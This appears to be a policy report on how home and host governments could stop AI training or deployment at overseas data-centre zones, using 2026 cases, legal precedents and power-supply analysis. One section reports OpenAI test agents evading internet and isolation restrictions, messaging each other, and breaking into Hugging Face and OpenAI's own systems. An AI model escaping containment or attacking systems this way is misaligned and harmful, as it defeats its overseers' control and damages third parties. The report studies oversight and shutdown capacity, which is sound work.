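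Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model. Americans could lawfully have kept using both, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

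The decision did not go through the usual interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no such review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). This helps explain how the government issued a written order within a day of Amazon's call. It also means other agencies had no formal chance to challenge Amazon's report before hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model.

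Anthropic carried out the order without anyone having to visit a data centre. Access through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also ended. No account describes how the government verified the stop. For Fable it hardly needed to, since any subscriber could see that the model was gone. Officials would have found it much harder to check that Anthropic's foreign employees had lost internal access.

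### What law the directive rested on

The government's claimed legal basis is known because Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on 16 June, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The department did not publish the letter, and on the night of the stop Anthropic could say only that the government had cited "national security authorities". In October, Perez still described the legal basis as unstated.

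Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick mentioned that risk in the letter but did not explain why these two models posed it. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's report.

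The legal dispute is over whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. Commerce had previously said that similar services were not exports. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 allowed remote use of cloud software on that basis, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

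Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities this way, access does give away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

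The legal case against the directive looks stronger than the case for it, but that made no difference in June. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, with no ruling reported before then. Fable had been offline for more than two weeks because Anthropic complied with the directive first and disputed it afterwards.

Commerce would have firmer legal ground in a data zone, at least before a model's weights arrived there. To run a model near Riyadh, a developer has to send its weights to Saudi Arabia, and the weights, unlike the model's answers, are probably controlled technology. Commerce could therefore block the next shipment of weights without arguing that answering a user's question is an export. The letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so once the weights were in the zone, Commerce could still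 stop the developer from passing them to a Saudi company, but it could not as easily stop the developer from running the model.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the evidence for it. The company said the method was narrow, the demonstration it had reviewed showed only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them too. It argued that recalling models on such evidence would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

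Later tests supported the company. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran the same test on eight other models, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

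The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of this argument, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The government has not published a technical case. It may have had a reason it could not disclose, but if so, it gave the company 90 minutes to act on a danger it would not describe.

A host state would also lose access to the model. The withdrawal weakened the cyber defences of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If Saudi ministries had been using Fable from servers near Riyadh, the same order would have cut them off, and the Saudi government would have had no formal role in the decision. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, advised companies to consider spreading their work across several models in case one disappears. The advice applies at least as well to a government whose hospitals or police rely on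 a model in a zone.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July but was still working to restore it on outside cloud platforms.

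Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, so users still face some disruption after the restart.

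The company promised much more than a fix for the reported flaw. It offered the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Some of this built on earlier cooperation, and nobody has published whether Commerce demanded any of it. But a company whose main product is offline has good reason to offer more than a repair, so the official who decides on the restart can get concessions without pressing hard for them.

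The directive shows that a home state can stop deployment worldwide through the company. It does not show whether a state can stop training, because it named two finished models and there are no reports that Anthropic paused a training run. The ban on foreign employees may have slowed the company's research, since many of its engineers are foreign-born. In the hypothetical zone, an identical directive would probably shut down the half that serves users and leave the training half running.

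### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and were looking for ways to pass a very difficult test. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal model that the company never planned to release.

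AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 12 July 2026. The company detected the intrusion in the following days, closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to law enforcement. It had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and knew that an AI system had carried it out, but it did not know which model or whose. The agents had worked through many short-lived machines and public services, so the company couldn't trace them to a particular data centre.

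Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion but had no way to stop the agents, which kept running and worked their way into OpenAI's own research systems from 13 to 19 July. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual activity, and began to shut down the test runs that day. It made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, somewhat by accident, and disclosed it on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

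Nobody with the legal power to order a halt could have used it effectively that week. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on 16 July, the Commerce Secretary would have known that an AI was breaking into an American company, but not which developer to serve with an order. A host government could have seen from electricity use that a data centre was busy, but could not have told whether its agents were writing software or breaking into another company's systems.

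OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several other signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal software service and crashed it. The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. But the security team did not know what the other team had seen in May, so it did not understand what had caused the damage. By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and to communicate. This is the clearest example of a bad restart in the three cases, and it happened at a company with full access to its own logs.

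After the July discovery, OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the internal model's weights, and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by attempting tasks, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour. No government is reported to have ordered any of this. The pause is good evidence that a developer can halt training for weeks when it is alarmed enough, although holding back a planned run is easier than interrupting one already running on thousands of chips.

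OpenAI also decided for itself when work could resume. The security company CrowdStrike helped it check its findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. None of the three is reported to have had a veto over the restart.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

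### The three cases compared

| | AWS in the UAE, March | Anthropic, June | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | Fire department | Commerce Department, after Amazon's report | Hugging Face for its own systems; OpenAI for its agents |
| Ordered | No separate order reported | Commerce Secretary, by letter | Each company internally |
| Carried out | Fire department, at the site | Anthropic, remotely | Hugging Face blocked the intrusion; OpenAI stopped the test runs |
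| Verified | AWS could see its machines were down | No official check reported; users could see Fable was gone | OpenAI, with outside help on the investigation |
| Allowed the restart | Local authorities, then limited by repairs | Commerce Department, in stages | OpenAI |
| Time to stop | Probably about an hour after the strike | Under five hours from the letter | Nine days from the first use of stolen credentials to the first stopped test runs |
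| Stopped training? | None reported | No | Yes, by OpenAI's own choice |
| Carries over to a zone | The physical method does; the legal ground covers fires | Yes for deployment, if the developer can and will obey | Yes; a state may not know which site or company to stop |

These times come from one case each, so they are only a rough guide, but they differ greatly. Suppose the model deployed in the hypothetical 500 MW zone started attacking Jordanian hospitals through rented machines in several other countries. Once Washington knew the source, it might get the model switched off in an afternoon. Saudi Arabia might cut the power in about an hour. Identifying the source could take more than a week, and until then the hospitals would have to defend themselves, as Hugging Face did.

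Saudi Arabia's duty to Jordan would not help much that week either, because it applies only once the Saudi government knows where the attack is coming from. The developer would have the logs, and might be the only one able to work out that its model was responsible. OpenAI's new alerts go to its researchers and security engineers. If a developer in the zone did the same, the Saudi government would learn of an alert only if someone at the company decided to tell it.

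## What earlier disputes show about cut supplies and conflicting orders

No company is known to have received opposite orders from two governments about an AI model, and no host state is known to have cut a tenant's power to stop a model. Governments have done both to other tenants, including a naval base, two embassies and a chipmaker. Those disputes are good evidence of how tenants respond to a cut and whom staff obey when orders conflict, but poor evidence about timing, because each lasted at least a week and an AI emergency could be over in hours.

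### Water at Guantanamo Bay

The US naval base at Guantanamo Bay is in a legal position much like a data zone's. Under a 1903 lease, Cuba kept "ultimate sovereignty" over the land and the United States got "complete jurisdiction and control". The base also depended on Cuba for its water, which the Cuban government pumped from a river about four and a half miles outside the gate and sold to the base.

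On 2 February 1964 the US Coast Guard seized four Cuban fishing boats less than two miles off an island in Florida, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Four days later Cuba shut off the water to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Fidel Castro said the base could have one hour of water a day until the Americans released the fishermen, Time reported.

The base had 14 million gallons in storage and normally used about 2 million a day, enough for a week without rationing. According to *The 1964 Water Crisis*, a chapter of the base's official history, its commanders limited water in homes to three one-hour periods a day, closed the swimming pools and sent for tankers. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Johnson on the day of the cut that from a military point of view "we're in no trouble", according to the Miller Center's *I Think It’s Dynamite* (1964), a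 transcript of their call. He was right, as two tankers brought 293 million gallons from Florida while the Navy moved a desalination plant from California and added to it. By 6 December the base could make 2.25 million gallons a day, at a cost of $10 million, and it has had its own water ever since.

The *White House Statement Declaring United States Determination To Guarantee the Security* (1964) accused Cuba of breaking a 1938 agreement to supply the water. Cuba presented the cut as a reprisal for the arrests. That would be a weak defence under the modern rules on countermeasures, since the boats were in American waters and the seizure was probably lawful. But no tribunal ruled on the question, and Washington replaced the supply without waiting for a ruling.

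The United States also replaced the base's Cuban workers. The day after the cut, Johnson's advisers argued over whether to dismiss them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). McNamara thought the base could not be secure while it employed them. Attorney General Robert Kennedy objected that this would punish people who had been loyal for decades, and CIA director John McCone added that other countries with American bases might fear the same treatment. Johnson sided with McNamara, and the Navy dismissed more than 2,000 people.

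Castro then accused the base of secretly drawing Cuban water through the closed pipes. On 17 February the commander, Rear Admiral John Bulkeley, had workmen cut the pipes open in front of fourteen journalists. The pipes were dry, which proved that the supply had stopped. Bulkeley then had the openings sealed, so Castro could never again use the water supply to pressure the base.

Cuba gained little from the cut. A Florida judge acquitted the 25 crewmen and gave the four captains $500 fines and suspended sentences, and all went home, according to Time's *End of the Water War*. The pressure may have helped a little, since Johnson agreed to lenient treatment the day after the cut, but Washington had seemed ready to let the men go before then.

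A host state therefore seems to gain more from threatening to cut a supply than from cutting it. If Saudi Arabia cut the power to the hypothetical 500 MW zone even once, the developer would have a strong reason to move its important work elsewhere. If the developer had a second training site, it would already have a substitute equivalent to Bulkeley's tankers.

### Electricity at two embassies

In January 2019 the United States recognized Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro. It also accepted Guaidó's envoy, Carlos Vecchio, as Venezuela's representative in Washington. American activists who considered Maduro the legitimate president moved into the Venezuelan embassy on 10 April and kept Vecchio out. On 26 April Vecchio formally asked the US government to help remove them, according to *Four Arrested at Embassy of Venezuela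 Appear in Court* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, 2019).

The electricity went off at about 8 p.m. on 8 May. Vecchio took responsibility, according to DCist's *Activists Inside the Venezuelan Embassy No Longer Have Water or Power*. Pepco, the local power company, would not discuss the matter. The activists said the Venezuelan government had paid all the bills and that the Secret Service had protected Pepco's crew. Despite the article's headline, the water stayed on.

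The activists also stayed, despite eight days without electricity. Police cleared the embassy on the morning of 16 May by going in and arresting the four who remained, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Police arrest activists squatting in Venezuelan Embassy* (2019).

The legality of both steps depended on who could consent on Venezuela's behalf. According to Perry's *Whose Embassy?*, the National Lawyers Guild, an American association of progressive lawyers, accused the US government of flouting the Vienna Convention. The US government replied that Venezuela had consented through Vecchio. No international court considered the argument. COHA's *Trump's Government Fails to Convict the 4 Protectors of Venezuelan Embassy*, an account sympathetic to the defendants, reports that the criminal trial of the four ended without a verdict in February 2020, and that the judge had not let the defence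 argue that Maduro's government had authorized them to be in the embassy.

The host had in effect chosen who spoke for the guest state and then acted on that person's request. A host could do the same in any zone whose protection depends on the guest state's consent. Estonia set up its server room in Luxembourg partly in case of an invasion. After one, two authorities might each claim to be the Estonian government, and Luxembourg would have to decide which of them could approve entry or ask for a shutdown. Rival claims to be the government are much less likely for a zone under American law, but two US departments could send conflicting requests and leave Saudi officials to pick one.

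Venezuela used the same method in Caracas in 2024 without the guest's approval. State-owned companies cut off electricity and restricted water at the Argentine embassy, where six opposition figures had taken refuge from arrest, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). MercoPress (2025) reported that five of them were still there almost three months later, relying on a generator and water trucks.

A power cut would stop the chips in a data zone as soon as the backup power ran out. Cuts took much longer to move the occupants of either embassy, because people can live in a dark building for months. The embassies are a better guide to how the developer's managers would react, since people who believe they are in the right will put up with a lot before giving in.

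### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, has factories in China and elsewhere, and is owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. In autumn 2025 the Dutch and Chinese governments each gave it orders, and a year later the company had still not recovered.

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, against Nexperia. He feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology, money and production out of Europe. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, operations and staff for a year, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. It also let Karremans block or reverse company decisions (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability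 Act*, 2025). He did not order production to stop. Separately, some of Nexperia's directors went to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which suspended Zhang and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

China's commerce ministry responded within four days. On 4 October it banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain components made in China, according to Nexperia. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that European car production lines stalled for several weeks.

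The Netherlands had authority over the head office, roughly as Washington would in the hypothetical zone, while China had the site, the workers and the border. In October, Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees to follow its own instructions and said they could refuse any outside order that its legal representative had not approved, even one sent through the company's email, according to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. Caixin Global's *Nexperia China Vows Stability as Dutch Freeze Sparks Global Supply Concerns* (2025) reported market rumours, which it described as unconfirmed, that the Dutch head office planned to stop paying the Chinese staff and revoke their access to internal systems.

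An AI developer would have one advantage over Nexperia's head office, which needs people in Dongguan to make chips there. An engineer in California can cancel a training job in Riyadh without local help, but only while the remote connection and the engineer's credentials work.

Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the suspension a constructive step in response to China's moves to restore supply. He probably acted largely because China had held back the chips, but China had also promised the United States in a trade deal that exports would resume, and Karremans said he no longer feared that Nexperia would move its headquarters.

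The suspension did not reunite the company, because the court's measures stayed in force. *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary of its early 2026 ruling, describes a severely disrupted production chain and a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company.

The dispute then moved further into the courts. On 1 September 2026, Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle* reported that a court in Dongguan had frozen about $300 million of Nexperia's assets. In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of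 up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order had no effect in China and that anyone who helped violate the Chinese freeze could be liable there, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Both courts could therefore impose penalties, but mostly only where their own bailiffs could enforce them. Wingtech's most obvious European asset is its stake in Nexperia, and the court had already put that stake under an administrator, so it probably had less left to threaten Wingtech with. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that in mid-November the court's appointees were asking investors about buying a stake. The appointees denied planning to divide the company, but Wingtech said they themselves had proposed separating the Chinese operations.

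### Laws against obeying a foreign order

A blocking statute forbids people and companies to comply with certain foreign laws or orders, and often lets anyone harmed by their compliance sue. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) has such a rule for foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and organizations. In 2026, Wingtech used that law to sue three Nexperia companies and three Dutch executives in a Guangdong court, according to *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. The court agreed to hear the case, but no judgment is known.

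The EU's 1996 blocking statute bans EU companies from complying with certain American sanctions. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the German phone company Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. The bank argued that Telekom had broken the statute by obeying the sanctions. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the ban applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with the sanctions, it has to prove that it wasn't.

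Although the law was written to stop companies from obeying Washington, the court also said that Telekom might still be allowed to end the contract. Before forcing Telekom to keep it, a national judge must weigh the losses the company would face in the United States, where its parent group earned about half its revenue. The judge must also consider whether the company asked the European Commission for an exemption, which Telekom had not done.

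The EU statute covers only the American laws listed in its annex, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It would not prevent a European developer from obeying a halt order under the FRONTIER Act unless the EU added that act to the list. Saudi Arabia could prevent the operator in its zone from obeying such an order with one sentence in the operator's agreement, forbidding it to interrupt a service without Saudi approval.

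The defence of foreign compulsion excuses a company in one country's courts for conduct that another country forced on it. In *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), an American refiner sued several oil suppliers under US antitrust law because they would not sell it Venezuelan crude. The suppliers showed that the Venezuelan authorities had forbidden the sales. A federal court in Delaware ruled for the suppliers, reasoning that companies in Venezuela had no choice but to obey. It refused to examine whether the order was valid under Venezuelan law.

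American courts have kept the defence narrow. The foreign government must generally have ordered the conduct, not just encouraged it, and the conduct must normally take place on its territory. A developer that kept a model running near Riyadh on Saudi instructions could argue that it met both conditions. But a judge would want to know why its engineers in California hadn't ended the job remotely, and a Saudi instruction not to would be a weak answer. The defence would be much stronger if Saudi officials had already cut off those engineers' access.

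A blocking statute changes the consequences of obeying an order, and the compulsion defence reduces the penalty for disobeying one, usually months or years afterwards. Neither physically halts a training run or deployment. During an emergency, the developer would have to guess how the courts would later treat its choice.

### What each state could do to the developer

The developer in the hypothetical zone would probably obey whichever state could hurt it more, and hurt it sooner. Its exposure to the two states would look roughly like this:

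| | United States | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Head office, bank accounts and most revenue | The chips in the zone, and any Saudi investment in the company |
| Staff | Senior managers and most engineers | Technicians on site, whom police could detain or stop from leaving |
| Criminal liability | Export law now; up to ten years in prison under the FRONTIER Act if it passes | Saudi criminal law, for anyone in the kingdom |
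| Chip supply | Licences for new and replacement chips | Customs clearance, and electricity for the chips already installed |

Saudi Arabia also has leverage, because it could seize the chips in the zone. If the whole zone used H100s, its roughly 357,000 chips would cost about $9 billion at $25,000 each. Seizing them would hurt even a very rich company, but it would also frighten every other tenant Saudi Arabia hoped to attract.

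### Washington orders a stop and Riyadh orders the model to continue

Suppose the US Commerce Secretary orders the developer to shut down its deployed model, and the Saudi government, whose ministries rely on it, orders the developer to keep it running. The developer would probably obey the US order, because its managers live in the United States and it needs American permission for its next chips. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic withdrew two models in June within hours of receiving an order whose legal basis was doubtful, although no second government was ordering it to keep them running.

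Washington also has the advantage of speed, because the developer could end the jobs before Saudi officials finished drafting their order. The officials would then need the developer's cooperation to restart the model. If Saudi officials acted first, they could disconnect the zone from the international network. The model would keep running for users inside the kingdom, and the engineers in California would lose control of it.

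The choice would then fall to on-site employees. The instructions to Nexperia's Chinese staff suggest that such employees may get orders and legal cover from someone much closer than head office. The comparison is imperfect because Nexperia China's managers had the support of a Chinese owner, while the developer's local managers would work for an American company. Still, a Saudi technician would most likely obey a police officer in the room, and few American prosecutors would want to charge the technician for doing so.

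The prediction reverses if HUMAIN runs the machines, because it would obey Riyadh and Washington could only threaten its future chip supplies.

### Riyadh orders a stop and Washington orders the model to continue

The US government has fewer ways to make a company keep a model running than to make it stop. Neither of the July 2026 bills would let an official order a company to keep a model running. If the US military were using the model, the government might invoke the Defense Production Act to demand the service it had ordered. Otherwise, a developer that obeyed a Saudi stop order would probably break no American law and would mainly face complaints from US officials.

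The developer would probably stop work in the zone, since it could hardly continue for long once Saudi Arabia cut the electricity. But it would also try to satisfy Washington by moving the work to its second site. Guantanamo took ten months to become independent of Cuban water, whereas a developer with spare chips and a recent checkpoint might need a day to move a training run. It could move a deployed model's users even faster. Saudi Arabia would then have the model off its territory, which may be all it wanted if the danger was to the Saudi grid, but would achieve very little if it thought the model was dangerous to everyone.

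Saudi officials would know this in advance, and they would share some of McCone's doubts from 1964. Other tenants would wonder whether they were next, so the officials would probably try persuasion for longer than the emergency allowed.

### A third state demands a stop

A government that can't threaten the developer's assets or staff has to rely on evidence. If the model were attacking Jordanian hospitals and Jordan sent convincing logs, the developer would probably stop it without waiting for an order, much as OpenAI shut down its own test runs in July. If China demanded that the developer stop a training run because the finished model might be dangerous, the developer would probably refuse and forward the demand to Washington. Stopping for a rival government would be commercially and politically disastrous at home, even if the warning were correct.

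A government with a large market, or the European Union, has more influence, but mostly over whether the model serves that market.

A third state that makes a scarce data-centre part could also put pressure on the developer by withholding it. China's ban on exports of fairly simple Nexperia components held up European car plants, and a data centre also depends on parts from many countries. But chips already running do not need new parts every day, so the pressure would probably take weeks to build. A government in a hurry would do better to call Washington or Riyadh. Jordan, for example, could cite Saudi Arabia's duty not to let its territory be used to harm other states.

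### Both states order a halt but disagree about the restart

If both governments have ordered a halt, the one that is slower to lift its order will probably keep the zone switched off. The developer would not restart against an American order, for the same reasons it stopped. If Washington lifted its order but Riyadh did not, the engineers could have American permission to restart and still have no electricity. After the fire in March, Amazon waited for local permission to restore power in the UAE, although nobody disputed that the site should reopen.

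Each state could also ask for something in exchange. Castro refused to restore Guantanamo's water until the fishermen were released, a demand that had nothing to do with water. Riyadh could demand access to the model's logs or an on-site team able to stop the model, and either demand would be reasonable after a real emergency. It could also ask for a copy of the weights, which Washington would almost certainly refuse to license. A protocol agreed in advance could rule out such demands, but without one the developer would have to negotiate with both governments while its chips sat idle.

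A developer may need approval from more than two authorities. In the Netherlands alone, Nexperia faced a minister's order and separate court measures, which remained in force after the minister suspended his order. An American halt could similarly involve Commerce, Homeland Security and a federal judge, while in Saudi Arabia the developer might need approval from the communications regulator as well as the security services.

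A Saudi refusal would harm the developer less than an American one, because the developer could resume the run at the second site once Washington lifted its own order. Riyadh would then have 500 MW of idle capacity.

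## How far power and network cuts can stop a training run or deployment

Engineers design most data centres to keep working when the grid fails, so a host state that disconnected a zone from the grid might not stop any chips. That depends on what backup power the site has and which machines it covers. A network cut isolates a model without turning it off, so it can end a deployment while leaving a training run going.

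### From the grid to the generators

When the grid supply fails, batteries take over at once. A large data centre typically has uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) of 2 to 5 MW each, which switch the servers to batteries, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. The batteries commonly hold about five minutes' power, and the diesel generators that take over from them usually start in less than a minute, which leaves time to retry an engine that fails to start.

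The best large-scale evidence that this works comes from Virginia's dense cluster of data centres. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line made the voltage dip six times in 82 seconds. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power. Many had controls that count dips and, after three within a minute, take the site off the grid until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW therefore stayed off the grid for hours, two and a half times the load of the hypothetical 500 MW zone.

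Virginia had a larger event of the same kind in July 2026. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon, wrote afterwards in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a facility switching to backup power this way "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". If Saudi Arabia only opened the breaker between the grid and the zone, the zone could also switch to its own generators. The grid operator's meter would show zero while the chips kept running, so a fall in grid demand is good evidence of a halt only if somebody also checks that the generators are off. The firefighters at Amazon's data centre in the UAE switched off its generators as well as its grid supply.

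Some AI sites have no backup power for their chips. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta relies on very dependable grid power instead of generators and UPS systems for its AI chips, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025). This makes sense for training, because a rare outage may cost less than hundreds of generators. A grid cut there would stop the chips almost immediately.

A developer could also install backup power for the machines that serve users but not for the training cluster. In the hypothetical zone, a grid cut would then stop the training run and leave the deployed model running on diesel generators.

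Chips also need cooling. Each Fairwater rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so if the coolant stopped, the rack would overheat very quickly and its servers would have to shut down. But cutting off the outside water supply, as Cuba did at Guantanamo, would achieve little at such a site, because Microsoft fills the cooling loop once and expects the water to last at least six years.

### How long the diesel lasts

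A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy, and a large generator turns just under 40% of that into electricity. It therefore burns about 0.26 litres for each kWh it supplies. Running the whole hypothetical zone on generators for 48 hours would take:

500,000 kW × 48 hours × 0.26 litres per kWh ≈ 6.2 million litres

Data centres commonly store enough generator fuel for one or two days. After that, the zone would need 130,000 litres delivered every hour, or nearly four large road tankers. Saudi police could turn the tankers back on a public road without entering the zone.

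Blocking the tankers would be too slow for most emergencies, and the developer could make the fuel last longer by running less of the zone. Shutting down the half used for training would stretch 48 hours' fuel to four days, and running only a tenth of the zone would stretch it to 20 days. That tenth would still have about 36,000 H100 chips, enough to serve a model to a great many users or run many agents.

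### Sites with their own power plant

A growing number of AI campuses generate their own electricity, mostly from gas. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) forecasts that about 3 gigawatts (GW) of American data-centre capacity will run this way by the end of 2026. In September OpenAI was about to open a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing capacity and more than 500 gas engines. The campus has no grid connection, so a grid operator cannot cut its power. A campus with both a grid connection and enough generation of its own can disconnect from the grid and keep running, which engineers call islanding.

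At sites that generate their own power from gas, the host's control shifts to the gas pipeline. One American campus has a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines, so the hypothetical zone would need about 100 million cubic feet a day. Storing that much on site is difficult, so the engines would stop soon after someone closed the valve. An operator could protect itself with a second pipeline, tanks of liquefied gas or engines that also burn another fuel, all of which Holbrook and colleagues list as ways for a campus to survive a fuel failure. A host that wanted to keep this control would have to limit these protections when it approved the plant.

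Solar power needs no fuel that officials could block. Abu Dhabi's state-backed project combines 5.2 GW of panels with 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries to supply 1 GW day and night, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President witnesses launch of world's first 24/7 Solar PV* (2025). At the same ratio, the hypothetical zone would need 2.6 GW of panels, which would cover tens of square kilometres. Saudi officials could easily disconnect panels outside the zone, but they would need a right to enter if the panels and batteries were inside. A nuclear reactor inside a zone would also be hard to stop by blocking fuel, because reactors typically run for a year or more between refuellings.

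### Who controls the electricity in the Gulf

Current plans in the Gulf mostly leave the host state in control of the power supply. According to *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), data-centre operators there generally cannot buy electricity directly from an independent power plant and must either buy it from a state-backed supplier or build their own plant.

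In Abu Dhabi the supplier is EWEC, which buys all the emirate's electricity and tells power plants how much to generate. The UAE–US campus is to draw on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. The emirate's national energy company, TAQA, is building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres and will sell the output to EWEC under a 24-year contract, according to Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing*. Enerdata's *Ansaldo Energia will provide gas turbines for a 1 GW project* gives May 2027 as the deadline for starting the plant.

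The nuclear plant is also state-owned and sends its power through the grid, so in Abu Dhabi nuclear supply adds to the host's control. Every company that would handle an instruction to reduce the campus's supply answers to the emirate. An operator that wanted its own plant could apply for a "self-supply" licence, but the emirate could grant it on the condition that the plant shuts down on request.

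Saudi Arabia's position is similar. National Grid SA runs the kingdom's transmission network, and its parent company, Saudi Energy, is majority state-owned, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026 Comparisons* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI is planning a site in the kingdom with HUMAIN. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) puts its size at 500 MW, the same as the hypothetical zone. The site's grid connection and backup power will be a good test of how much control the kingdom keeps.

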